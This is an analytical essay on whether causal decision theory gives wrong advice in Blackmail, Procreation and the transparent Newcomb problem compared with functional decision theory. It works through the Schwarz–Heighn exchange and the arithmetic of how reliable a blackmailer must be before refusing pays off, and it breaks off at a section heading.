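# Does causal decision theory fail Blackmail, Procreation and the transparent Newcomb problem?

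## What are the three problems, and what do the two theories say about them?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), the rational choice is the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility, given what you have observed. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), describes CDT as the most popular form of decision theory. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rival from outside academic philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), hold that you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

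CDT and FDT agree about most everyday choices. They disagree when somebody has predicted what you will do, or when somebody else decides by the same procedure as you, as in Blackmail, Procreation and the transparent Newcomb problem. Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, described all three in a blog post that grew out of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Defenders of FDT hold that CDT fails such problems because its followers attract blackmailers and miss out on a million dollars, while followers of FDT do not. Schwarz thinks CDT gets them right and calls FDT's recommendations "insane".

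### The three problems

In Blackmail, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she threatens to expose him, he can pay her hush money, or he can refuse and expose her as a blackmailer, which would also reveal his secret and hurt them both. Paying is less bad for Donald, and Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to threaten him. If she had known that he would refuse no matter how much it hurt him, she would have left him alone. Later in the post, Schwarz gives a starker version in which your secret would ruin you if it came out and a single payment of $1 would keep it quiet.

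He adds two important clarifications. First, the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how you will react, but not infallible, so even a person who would refuse may occasionally receive a threat. Second, you are rationally certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. This removes the ordinary reason for refusing, which is to deter future blackmailers. A follower of CDT could otherwise accept that reason, since deterrence would be a causal consequence of refusing.

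The transparent Newcomb problem is a variant of a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. A demon invites people to an experiment and places each of them in front of two boxes. The left-hand box contains a thousand dollars. The right-hand box contains either a million or nothing. A participant may take only the right-hand box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). If the demon has predicted that the participant will one-box, she has put the million in; if she has predicted two-boxing, she has left the right-hand box empty. She is very good at predicting, the participants know it, and each of them cares only about getting as much money as possible. In Nozick's original the box that may hold the million is opaque. Here both boxes are transparent, so the participant sees what the demon has done before choosing. (Yudkowsky and Soares word the demon's rule a little differently, so that only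 the participant's response to a full box counts.)

In Procreation, which involves no predictor, you are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make your life miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father once faced the same choice and that he followed FDT. You value existing very highly, even miserably, so you rank a life without the misery first, a miserable life well below that, and never having existed last. Schwarz stipulates only that you have reason to think your father faced the same choice, not that he certainly did, and he insisted on this in 2022 when a commenter objected that the case was impossible.

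### Expected utility and CDT

Decision theorists represent how good an outcome is for an agent by a number, its utility, and how confident she is that something is true by a probability between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, a plain-language essay on the theories at issue here, has an example about a walk. Suppose that a sunny walk without an umbrella is worth 10 to you and a sunny walk with one 8, that a rainy walk with an umbrella is worth 2, and that a soaking is worth −5. The chance of rain is 20 per cent. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and taking it has 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. You should leave it at home, by a whisker. In general,

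$$EU(a) = \sum_j P_a(o_j)\, U(o_j),$$

where $U(o_j)$ is the utility of outcome $o_j$ and $P_a(o_j)$ is its probability on the supposition that you do $a$.

The theories disagree only about that subscript. In the umbrella case, it hardly matters how you make the supposition, because the weather doesn't depend on what you carry. But it would be a bad argument for taking up smoking that you will either get cancer or not, and would enjoy life more with cigarettes than without in either case. This argument treats cancer as independent of smoking. The probabilities of the outcomes must be allowed to depend on the act, and one then has to decide what kind of dependence should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* holds that it should be causal, not merely evidential.

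Yudkowsky and Soares make this precise with a method due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a probability distribution $P$ over the variables that matter to her choice, and a graph $G$ whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, she intervenes on the variable for her act, an operation Pearl writes as "do". She sets that variable to the value in question and recalculates the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows. All other variables keep the values or probabilities they had before. In Newcomb's problem no arrow runs from the choice to the demon's prediction, since the demon predicted first. So when a follower of CDT imagines taking one box and then two, the contents of the boxes are the same in both scenarios.

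Their formula for CDT, the third equation in the paper, is

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x) := \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available acts, $x$ is what the agent has observed, $V$ is the utility of the outcome and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expectation. "Argmax" picks out the act for which the expression after it is greatest. For each available act, the agent should take what she has observed as given, suppose that she intervenes to perform the act, hold fixed everything the act does not cause, and work out the expected utility. She should then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Not every causal decision theorist works with graphs, but the verdicts below depend only on the act having no effect on a prediction already made.

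Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you learned you had done it. Its formula therefore treats the act as evidence and contains no intervention. In the original Newcomb problem, a follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside, while a follower of CDT takes both boxes.

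### Subjunctive dependence and FDT

FDT keeps the idea of intervening but replaces causal dependence with a wider relation, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither influences the other. A cosmic ray might have struck one of the circuits, but if both calculators work properly, their displays have to match, because both depend on the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function in this way, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function.

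The calculators need not have a common origin. Humans may have built one and aliens the other, each having discovered arithmetic independently. A coincidental match is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not subjunctively depend on anything they share, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the Paris buyer had chosen a green one. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

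A good predictor resembles the other calculator. Schwarz's demon presumably predicts your choice by forming a model of you. To the extent that the model is accurate, her prediction and your choice depend on the same function, which takes your situation as input and gives your decision as output. In Procreation, the father has the same role. If he followed FDT and faced the same choice, he worked through the same procedure on the same question a generation earlier. None of this requires a signal to travel into the past, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that a follower of FDT can have ordinary beliefs about physics.

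What changes is the thing she varies when she compares her options. A follower of CDT asks what would happen if she performed this act or that one. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure had this output or that one, and she lets everything that subjunctively depends on the output change along with it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the contrast in terms of where the agent stands: in a CDT agent's causal model the agent is outside the environment, whereas FDT places her decision process inside the model with everything else. The corresponding formula, the fourth equation in Yudkowsky and Soares, is

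$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) := \operatorname*{argmax}_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}\big(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a\big)\big).$$

Under this formula, the agent supposes, for each available act, that her decision procedure outputs that act given her model of the world and what she has observed. She changes everything that depends on this output to match, calculates the expected utility, and then chooses the act with the highest result. The definition isn't circular, even though the theory's name appears on both sides. On the left, the name stands for the act she ends up choosing. Inside the brackets, where the inputs are underlined, it names a variable in her model, and she can name the answer before she knows it, just as one can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the addition. The graph $G$ now has to contain logical connections as well as causal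 ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares take such a graph as given because nobody yet has a general method for constructing one.

The formulas differ in which variable the agent changes. In CDT it is a physical fact about what her body does on this occasion, while in FDT it is a logical fact about what a certain procedure outputs for a certain input. That logical fact may show up in several places at once.

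They also differ in what becomes of the agent's observations, which is easier to overlook. The CDT formula contains the condition OBS = $x$. A follower of CDT who sees a million dollars in the right-hand box therefore sets aside every possibility in which the box is empty, and compares her options within what remains. The FDT formula has no such condition. The observation appears only in the name of the variable to be changed: an agent who sees a full box varies the output of her procedure for the input "full box", and an agent who sees an empty box varies its output for "empty box". The observation tells her which output to consider. It does not restrict the scenarios in which she considers it. So an agent who is looking at a million dollars may evaluate two-boxing by way of a scenario in which the million isn't there. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this openly. The agent still believes her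 eyes, they hold, but the scenarios she uses to rank her options are tools for choosing and need not agree with what she believes. (They prefer a version of FDT in which the agent selects a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation, but they add that this makes no difference in the dilemmas of their paper.)

FDT's three notorious verdicts all depend on this treatment of observations. Suppose an agent intervened on the output of her procedure, as FDT requires, but conditioned on what she had seen, as CDT requires. After receiving the blackmailer's letter, she would compare only scenarios in which the letter had come, so she would pay. She would take both boxes if she saw that the box was full. And because she would know that she exists, she would have no reason to procreate in order to exist.

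### The verdicts

In Blackmail, a follower of CDT pays. The threat has already arrived, nothing she does now will undo it, and she would rather lose a dollar than be ruined. A follower of FDT instead compares two scenarios. In one, her decision procedure outputs "pay" when she is threatened, and the blackmailer foresees this and sends the threat. In the other, it outputs "refuse", and the blackmailer very probably foresees this and never writes. She prefers the second scenario, so she refuses even though she has already received the letter.

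The transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. The right-hand box either contains a million dollars or is empty, the participant can see which, and her choice will not change it. Taking the left-hand box as well adds a thousand dollars either way, so a follower of CDT takes both. A follower of FDT who sees that the right-hand box is full takes only that box. She reasons that if her decision procedure told her to take both boxes when she saw a full one, the demon would probably have predicted this and left the right-hand box empty.

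In Procreation, a follower of CDT reasons that her father made his decision long ago, so she exists whatever she decides now. Having a child would only make her miserable, so she does not have one. Schwarz gets the opposite result for FDT. Supposing that FDT recommends not procreating means supposing that every follower of FDT who ever faces the choice does not procreate, and her father may well have been one. On that supposition, there is a significant probability that she was never born. She would rather be miserable than never have been born, so she procreates.

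| Problem | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Pay | Refuse |
| Procreation | Do not procreate | Procreate |
| Transparent Newcomb, right-hand box full | Take both boxes | Take only the right-hand box |

EDT also disagrees with FDT on Blackmail and the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent following EDT pays the blackmailer and takes both boxes, because once the agent has received the letter or seen what is in the box, its choice is no longer evidence about either.

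Only the FDT column depends on how good anyone is at predicting. A follower of FDT will pay a blackmailer who makes threats by mistake often enough, given the stakes. Schwarz granted this in 2022, but maintained that under FDT you should refuse to pay even $1 to some highly reliable but imperfect blackmailers. FDT likewise recommends one-boxing only if the demon predicts well enough. In Procreation, its verdict depends on how likely it is that the father followed FDT in the same situation, and on how much worse never existing would be than a miserable life. That entry in the table also rests on Schwarz's own application of FDT, since Yudkowsky and Soares's paper contains no such case. At least one reader of his post denied that the father's decision and the child's are linked in the way he supposes.

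## What exactly is the charge, and what argument was given for it?

The two sides mostly agree about what CDT and FDT recommend, but they disagree about whether CDT's recommendations count against it. Schwarz opened his post with a view he took to be standard among decision theorists, that in some situations, including Blackmail, you would be better off if you were irrational. On the traditional view, this is bad luck for rational people and no criticism of how they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that if the supposedly irrational choice leaves people better off, it is the rational choice, and a theory that condemns it is mistaken.

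### The exchange between Schwarz and Heighn

Schwarz's post dates from 2018. Heighn, who defended FDT in a string of posts between 2021 and 2025, published *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* on 5 January 2022. It appeared on LessWrong, a web forum where FDT has many supporters.

The charge comes late in that reply, in answer to Schwarz's argument that you can get agents who refuse blackmail by changing what they care about, without giving them FDT. If Donald is so proud that he would rather take Stormy down with him than submit, he should refuse even according to CDT. Heighn objected that this changes the problem, and pointed out that Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov by defining the opening position as a win. He said that Schwarz had described new problems that CDT solves, but that CDT "still fails the original problems".

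Schwarz replied in the comments, "You don't give any argument for this." His own intuition was that CDT gets Blackmail, Procreation and the transparent Newcomb problem right and FDT gets them wrong, and he was willing to bet that most people would agree. He allowed that intuitions can be wrong, but thought a counter-intuitive view needs better arguments than an intuitive one, and he knew of no good argument for FDT's verdicts. He also said he had meant to change what agents care about. If he wanted to build agents who do well for themselves, he would make them care about other people and their own integrity, not make them follow FDT.

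Heighn admitted that he could have made his argument clearer. He argued that CDT fails these problems because he would be worse off following it than following FDT. Stormy blackmails followers of CDT but not followers of FDT. In the transparent Newcomb problem, followers of CDT find the right-hand box empty and get $1,000, while followers of FDT find it full and get $1 million.

Most of this was already in Heighn's original post, but there he used it to rebut Schwarz's claim that there is an "obvious sense" in which CDT agents do better. He offered it only in the comments as the reason CDT's advice is wrong.

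### Which three problems did Heighn mean?

In his answer to Schwarz's comment, Heighn uses "the three problems" to mean the ones Schwarz's post begins with: Blackmail, the Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin, and the transparent Newcomb problem. He can seem to be saying that CDT fails Procreation too, because the comment lists Blackmail, Procreation and the transparent Newcomb problem. But he conceded that CDT does better in Procreation as Schwarz wrote it, and argued only that a revised version would be a better test.

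In the Twin case, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone. Each can confess or remain silent, and each cares only about her own sentence. If both confess, they get five years each. If both remain silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Twinky gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever her clone does. If she follows CDT, she therefore confesses. Her clone reasons the same way, so they serve five years each. If they both follow FDT, they remain silent and serve one year each.

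Schwarz's post also called FDT's recommendation in the Twin case "insane". In his reply to Heighn he withdrew the word for this case, which he described as tricky, but kept it for the others. He still holds that CDT is right to recommend that Twinky confess, because he regards her situation as a Newcomb problem and he is a two-boxer. Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing, in 1979, that the two problems have the same structure. The clone's choice corresponds to the demon's prediction, and confessing corresponds to taking the extra thousand dollars.

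Schwarz may have softened because Twinky doesn't know what her clone has done, whereas Donald has already received the threat and the participant in the transparent Newcomb problem can see into the box. Replacing the Twin case with Procreation makes Heighn's charge look weaker than it was, because it removes the problem that Schwarz found tricky and adds one that Heighn had already conceded.

### The argument step by step

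For any one of these problems, Heighn's argument can be written as follows:

1. In this problem, followers of CDT get less than followers of FDT.
2. The comparison is a fair one.
3. If a theory's followers get less than a rival's in a fair comparison, the theory gives wrong advice in that problem.

It follows that CDT gives wrong advice in the problem. This is called a why-rich argument, after the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?". In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz describes an argument of this kind as the main one for one-boxing in Newcomb's original problem.

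In premise 1, "get less" could mean either of two things. The first is the average payoff by type, which is what agents with a given disposition get on average across every situation that could arise in the set-up, including never being blackmailed. The second is the payoff in the situation faced, which is what an agent gets from an act once the threat has arrived or the boxes are in view. Heighn means the average payoff by type. CDT does better on the payoff in the situation faced, since a Donald who has already received the threat loses less by paying.

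Schwarz made this distinction in his post. In January 2019 he conceded to a commenter that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better, on average across a population, than purely selfish followers of CDT. But he didn't think this average was an adequate test of a decision theory. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how people came to face them. He added that he couldn't prove his test was better.

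Premise 2 is meant to exclude rigged contests. If a mind reader gives a million dollars to everyone who follows EDT, that doesn't show that EDT gives good advice. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, including what she would do in circumstances that don't arise. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the demon responds to a prediction of the choice and doesn't care how the participant arrives at it. Schwarz objects that followers of CDT needn't accept this. They will say that the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the participant can't control at all.

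The same disagreement came up in Schwarz's exchange with Heighn. Schwarz had imagined someone who punishes agents for following FDT, and Heighn asked what would happen if someone punished agents for following CDT. Schwarz answered that this is what happens in Newcomb's problem. Heighn disagreed, saying that the problem punishes two-boxers and that nobody forces a follower of CDT to two-box.

Another commenter doubted that there was any neutral way to compare decision theories' performance, and quoted the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, who thinks that agreeing on a measure of performance is probably as hard as agreeing on a decision theory. Heighn replied that the problems come with a measure, the utilities stated in them. But the two sides disagree about whether to add up those utilities over everyone who might have received a threat or only over those who did, and the problems don't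 specify which.

### Wrong advice, or a poor theory to have?

Premise 3 moves from how a theory's followers fare to whether its advice is correct. One could draw a weaker conclusion from the same facts, that CDT is a poor theory to have if you are going to face problems like these. This is close to a truism once we have agreed to measure success by average payoff by type. The stronger conclusion, that Donald acts wrongly when he pays, needs a further argument.

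Schwarz nearly accepts the weaker conclusion but rejects the stronger one. He thinks it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should give an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. For purely selfish agents in a world like ours, he says, the answer might be FDT. He still thinks that Donald should pay. The engineer can affect whether the threat comes because she chooses before any blackmailer has decided whom to threaten, whereas Donald chooses after he has been threatened.

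Heighn doesn't separate the two conclusions, because he thinks decision theory is about which kind of agent to be. (He says in his post that he is interested in FDT because he wants the right decision theory for an artificial superintelligence.) He argued about this in 2023 with a blogger called omnizoid, who wrote in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that nobody disputes that one-boxing types are better off on average. Omnizoid considered this beside the point, because a decision theory is supposed to tell us what is rational, not what kind of agent we would like to be. Heighn simply denied this in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*.

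If Heighn is right about what decision theories are for, the argument doesn't need premise 3. But a follower of CDT has no reason to accept his view, so he can't use it as a premise against her. The charge that CDT *fails* Blackmail is about the theory's advice, so it requires the stronger conclusion.

### Is FDT finished enough to compare?

Schwarz has another complaint, about premise 1. In his reply to Heighn, he said that FDT is only an underdeveloped sketch, not yet a theory as CDT and EDT are. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could know what its followers would get.

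In FDT, the agent evaluates each available act by supposing that her decision procedure outputs it. At most one of these acts is the procedure's real output, so for every other act she is supposing a mathematical falsehood, such as 6288 + 1048 = 3159. Schwarz thinks we have no good models of how to do this.

When mathematicians prove something by contradiction, they reason from an impossible supposition, such as that there is a largest prime, and derive an absurdity. In such proofs they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT worked like this, an agent who supposed that FDT recommended two-boxing could conclude that the right-hand box would be empty, but she could equally well conclude that it would contain a million dollars.

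The supposition also creates a problem for her probabilities. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic while she makes it, and some of that arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. A probability function that assigns 1 to some statements must also assign 1 to everything they entail. Hers would assign 1 both to the arithmetic and to something the arithmetic rules out, so it would no longer be a probability function in the ordinary sense. This affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference and belief, applies to FDT as it does to CDT. According to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that suppositions keep probabilities coherent.

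Finally, it isn't clear how much the agent may hold fixed when she imagines FDT giving a different output. Suppose FDT in fact outputs one act for this problem and another for some different problem. If the second output also changes when she imagines changing the first, FDT may sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of doing something else on another occasion.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, and they say that working out from observation what depends on what is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. But they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also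 doesn't have to reason about impossibilities in general. She only has to work out things like how a predictor's forecast would differ if her procedure had a different output, and people seem to do this fairly well when they notice that someone is trying to predict them.

The twin prime example doesn't quite fit, because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, and mathematicians who explore its denial are exploring something that may be true. A competent follower of FDT can be almost certain that she will one-box, but she must still work out what would be true if her procedure gave a different output. The appeal to ordinary practice is more convincing, though it shows only that people have usable heuristics.

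None of this weakens premise 1 much. We don't need a complete theory of impossible suppositions to know what FDT is meant to recommend in Blackmail and the transparent Newcomb problem, and Schwarz and FDT's defenders agree on what it is meant to recommend.

### The charge without FDT

The argument doesn't need to mention FDT. In a LessWrong thread about Schwarz's post, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one commenter observed that a blackmailer needn't know or care why her victim would expose her. He may follow FDT or just be naturally stubborn, but she stays away because she expects him to do it. The demon likewise responds to what participants would do, whatever theory they hold. So in premise 1 we can replace "followers of FDT" with "people who would refuse" or "people who would one-box". We only have to compare people who want the same things, since Schwarz's Donald follows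 CDT and still refuses out of pride.

Readers who prefer to compare CDT with a worked-out rule can use an older one. Schwarz mentions two that closely resemble FDT, and says that cases like Blackmail and the Twin case motivated both. Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory says, roughly, that you should do whatever the most beneficial disposition would have you do. David Gauthier defended constrained maximisation in *Morals by Agreement*. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even where she could gain by cheating them, because people with this disposition get opportunities that others don't. Gauthier developed the idea for cooperation, but one can extend it to refusing blackmail and leaving the thousand dollars behind.

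Such rules don't require anyone to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Donald only has to suppose that he is the kind of person who refuses, which is true of some people and not others. If he had been that kind of person, a blackmailer who studied him would probably have noticed, by ordinary cause and effect. Schwarz wondered why Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't used a supposition like this. They do consider a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They object that the predictor is predicting the function the agent actually uses, so she would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. This objection is good if the predictor reasons about FDT in the abstract, but it has less force if the blackmailer formed her opinion by watching Donald.

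The charge against CDT can therefore survive objections that defeat FDT. But it also lends FDT no special support, since a stubborn person with no theory would do just as well against Stormy. Procreation is the exception, because FDT's verdict there depends on what the father's theory recommended to him, which the child's own stubbornness doesn't affect.

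## Do CDT agents end up worse off in Blackmail?

A CDT agent pays once she receives the threat. In Heighn's sense, she ends up worse off if people disposed to pay do worse on average than people disposed to refuse. This depends on how reliably the blackmailer tells the two kinds of people apart, and on how large the demand is compared with the threatened damage.

### Heighn's example

After Schwarz pointed out that his blackmailer was good but not perfect, Heighn assigned numbers to the payoffs and to her accuracy. Donald gets 0 if Stormy leaves him alone, −1 if she threatens him and he pays, and −9 if she threatens him and he refuses. Her accuracy is $p$ whether or not a person would pay.

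Suppose Donald would refuse. With probability $p$ Stormy foresees this and leaves him alone. With probability $1-p$ she mistakes him for a payer and threatens him, which costs him 9. Now suppose he would pay. With probability $p$ she foresees that and threatens him, which costs him 1, and with probability $1-p$ she takes him for a refuser and he loses nothing. The average payoffs by type are therefore

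$$\text{refusers: } -9(1-p), \qquad \text{payers: } -p,$$

and they are equal when $p = 0.9$. If Stormy is right 99 per cent of the time, refusers lose 0.09 on average and payers lose 0.99, eleven times as much. If she is right only 80 per cent of the time, refusers lose 1.8 and payers 0.8.

Heighn concluded that FDT recommends refusing when $p$ is above 0.9 and paying when it is below. In the same comment he wrote, without any such condition, that Stormy blackmails followers of CDT and not followers of FDT. That is strictly true only if she never makes a mistake. If her accuracy is below 0.9, followers of FDT pay just as followers of CDT do, she threatens both equally often, and neither group is worse off than the other.

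### The demand and the damage

Nothing depends on the numbers 1 and 9. Let $c$ be the cost of paying and $L$ the loss from refusing, with $L$ greater than $c$. Refusers then average $-L(1-p)$ and payers $-cp$, so refusing has the better average if and only if

$$p > \frac{L}{L+c}.$$

The smaller the demand is relative to the damage, the more accurate the blackmailer must be for refusers to do better than payers. In Schwarz's starkest version, paying $1 would save you from ruin. If we set ruin at a million dollars and treat dollars as utilities, the threshold is an accuracy of 1,000,000/1,000,001, which allows about one mistake in a million. Against a blackmailer who is right 99.9 per cent of the time, far better than anyone could expect of Stormy, refusers lose $1,000 on average and payers lose just under a dollar, so a follower of FDT would pay.

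Making the ruin worse doesn't help the case against FDT as one might expect. It makes refusing look crazier, but it also means that the blackmailer must be even more reliable before a follower of FDT refuses. If ruin is as bad as losing ten million dollars, she pays unless the blackmailer errs less than about once in ten million cases.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a problem at the other extreme, Counterfactual Blackmail, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code, and can predict it perfectly, has written a computer virus that will crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, only a payment of $100 million from the agent within 24 hours will stop it. He is very risk averse and releases it only if he is quite sure that the agent will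 pay. A CDT agent pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory, because the researcher would never have released the virus against an agent that would refuse. Here the demand is two thirds of the loss, so even if the researcher sometimes makes mistakes, refusers do better on average as long as his accuracy is above 0.6.

### Mechanical Blackmail

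Yudkowsky and Soares adapted this problem in the last part of their paper and called their version Mechanical Blackmail. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

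In the first version of the case, the blackmailer predicts perfectly. In the second, she always threatens people who would pay, but with probability 0.0009 she also mistakenly threatens someone who would refuse. Payers then lose $1,000 every time, while refusers lose a million dollars in 0.09 per cent of cases, or $900 on average. A follower of FDT refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

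They add that she pays if the chance of error is 0.011 per cent instead. This must be a slip, because refusers would then lose only $110 on average, and refusing would look better than before. On their figures, the two averages are equal at an error rate of 0.1 per cent. They probably meant 0.11 per cent, at which refusers lose $1,100 on average.

| Problem | Cost of paying | Loss from refusing | Refusing has the better average if $p$ is above |
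|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 0.6 |
| Heighn's example | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | about 0.999 |
| Schwarz's $1 demand, with ruin at a million | $1 | $1,000,000 | about 0.999999 |

The table uses Heighn's assumption that the blackmailer is equally accurate about payers and refusers. The paper instead assumes that she never overlooks a payer, so the exact threshold for Mechanical Blackmail differs very slightly between the two.

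### Why accuracy is not enough

The difference between the two assumptions is negligible here, but it can be large elsewhere. Let $r$ be the probability that the blackmailer threatens you if you would refuse, and $q$ the probability that she threatens you if you would pay. Refusers lose $rL$ on average and payers lose $qc$, so refusing has the better average if and only if

$$\frac{r}{q} < \frac{c}{L}.$$

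Whether payers end up worse off than refusers depends on how often she threatens refusers relative to payers, compared with the size of the demand relative to the loss. Heighn's formula is the special case in which $r = 1-p$ and $q = p$.

A single accuracy figure may not reveal this ratio. Keep Heighn's costs of 1 and 9, and imagine a timid blackmailer who threatens only 5 per cent of payers and 0.1 per cent of refusers. She misclassifies nearly every payer, so in a population with equal numbers of each type she is right only about 52 per cent of the time. Yet refusers do better than payers against her, losing 0.009 on average rather than 0.05. A reckless blackmailer who threatens every payer and 20 per cent of refusers classifies 90 per cent of the same population correctly, but refusers do worse against her, losing 1.8 on average while payers lose 1.

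A version of this problem came up in Heighn's 2023 debate with omnizoid, who had described a blackmailer with a one in a googol chance of blackmailing someone who wouldn't give in. (A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros.) Heighn noticed that this could mean two things. If it means that a refuser has a one in a googol chance of being threatened, a refuser loses almost nothing on average, and FDT recommends refusing. If it means that the blackmailer threatens everyone and only one person in a googol refuses, she isn't predicting anything. Refusing then doesn't make a threat less likely, so FDT recommends paying.

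The rates also have to describe what would happen to the same person with each disposition. Suppose a blackmailer leaves everyone from a certain village alone because its inhabitants are known to be stubborn. Refusers may then do better on average than payers because many refusers come from the village. An outsider who became a refuser would receive just as many threats as before, so neither an engineer nor a follower of FDT would count the villagers' good fortune as a reason for the outsider to refuse.

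A real blackmailer who gets hurt when her victim refuses has a reason to avoid threatening refusers, but how selective she needs to be depends on how common they are. In Mechanical Blackmail she gains $1,000 from each payer she threatens and loses $1,000,000 on each refuser, so to profit she must threaten more than a thousand payers for every refuser. If payers and refusers are equally common, she profits only if $r/q$ is below 1/1000, which is also when refusers do better than payers on average. But if only one person in a hundred is a refuser, she can be much less selective. She still profits if she threatens every payer and 9 per cent of refusers, and then refusers lose $90,000 on average while payers lose $1,000. A lone refuser among people who nearly always pay may do very badly, because a blackmailer has too little to gain from identifying him.

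### The comment of October 2022

In October 2022, a reader whom Schwarz addresses as James raised the question of fallibility on Schwarz's blog. James thought the $1 case relied on an intuition about ratios. If a blackmailer can hurt you by $100,000, he thought, you probably shouldn't pay her $99,000 but probably should pay her $1. He said FDT has the same implication, because if there is some probability that the blackmailer threatens you whatever you are like, a follower of FDT will pay any demand below a threshold that the theory determines.

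Suppose the blackmailer threatens an agent unconditionally with probability $e$ and otherwise predicts her perfectly. She then always receives a threat if she would pay, and receives one with probability $e$ if she would refuse. A follower of FDT therefore pays if $e$ is greater than the ratio of the demand to the threatened loss. If that loss is $100,000, she pays a demand of $1 if $e$ is greater than 1 in 100,000, but pays a demand of $99,000 only if $e$ is greater than 0.99.

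Schwarz granted this but held to his claim that FDT tells you to refuse some highly reliable blackmailers, and he was right. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in two million and ruin costs a million dollars, refusing costs 50 cents on average and paying costs about a dollar.

So the counterexample stands, and Schwarz needs only one. But James was right that much of its force comes from our judgment about ordinary blackmailers. We would say "Of course you should pay!" about any blackmailer we are likely to meet, and a follower of FDT would agree. The theories disagree only if the blackmailer makes fewer than one such mistake in a million and has just made one. When James quoted Schwarz's clarification about the blackmailer, it said only that she was not infallible. The post now includes the words "but extremely reliable", which Schwarz may have added in response.

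### After the threat has arrived

Once Donald has received the threat, he loses $c$ if he pays and $L$ if he refuses. Paying therefore saves him $L-c$, which is 8 in Heighn's example, $999,000 in Mechanical Blackmail and $999,999 in Schwarz's example. This saving doesn't depend on how accurately the blackmailer predicts. Omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, took the comparison after the threat to be the only one that matters, because someone already in the situation cares only about the utility they can still get.

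Suppose 10,000 refusers and 10,000 payers face the Mechanical Blackmail problem, with the error rate of 0.0009. All the payers receive letters and lose $1,000 each, $10 million in total. Nine of the refusers receive letters and lose $1 million each, $9 million in total, and the other 9,991 lose nothing. The refusers do better as a group, but each of the nine who received a letter could have saved $999,000 by paying.

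If $r/q$ is below $c/L$, followers of FDT refuse and have the better average payoff by type, while followers of CDT have the better payoff once a threat has arrived. If $r/q$ is above $c/L$, followers of both theories pay and do equally well on both measures. So followers of FDT never have the worse average, provided they know the rates, and followers of CDT never lose more to a threat that has already arrived. Someone who refuses whatever the odds has neither guarantee.

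Heighn's claim that followers of CDT get less in Blackmail is therefore true of average payoff by type, as long as the blackmailer is selective enough for the size of her demand. (How rarely followers of FDT receive the threat is already included in that average. Whether its rarity also disqualifies the other comparison is a separate question.)

### Giving Donald some pride

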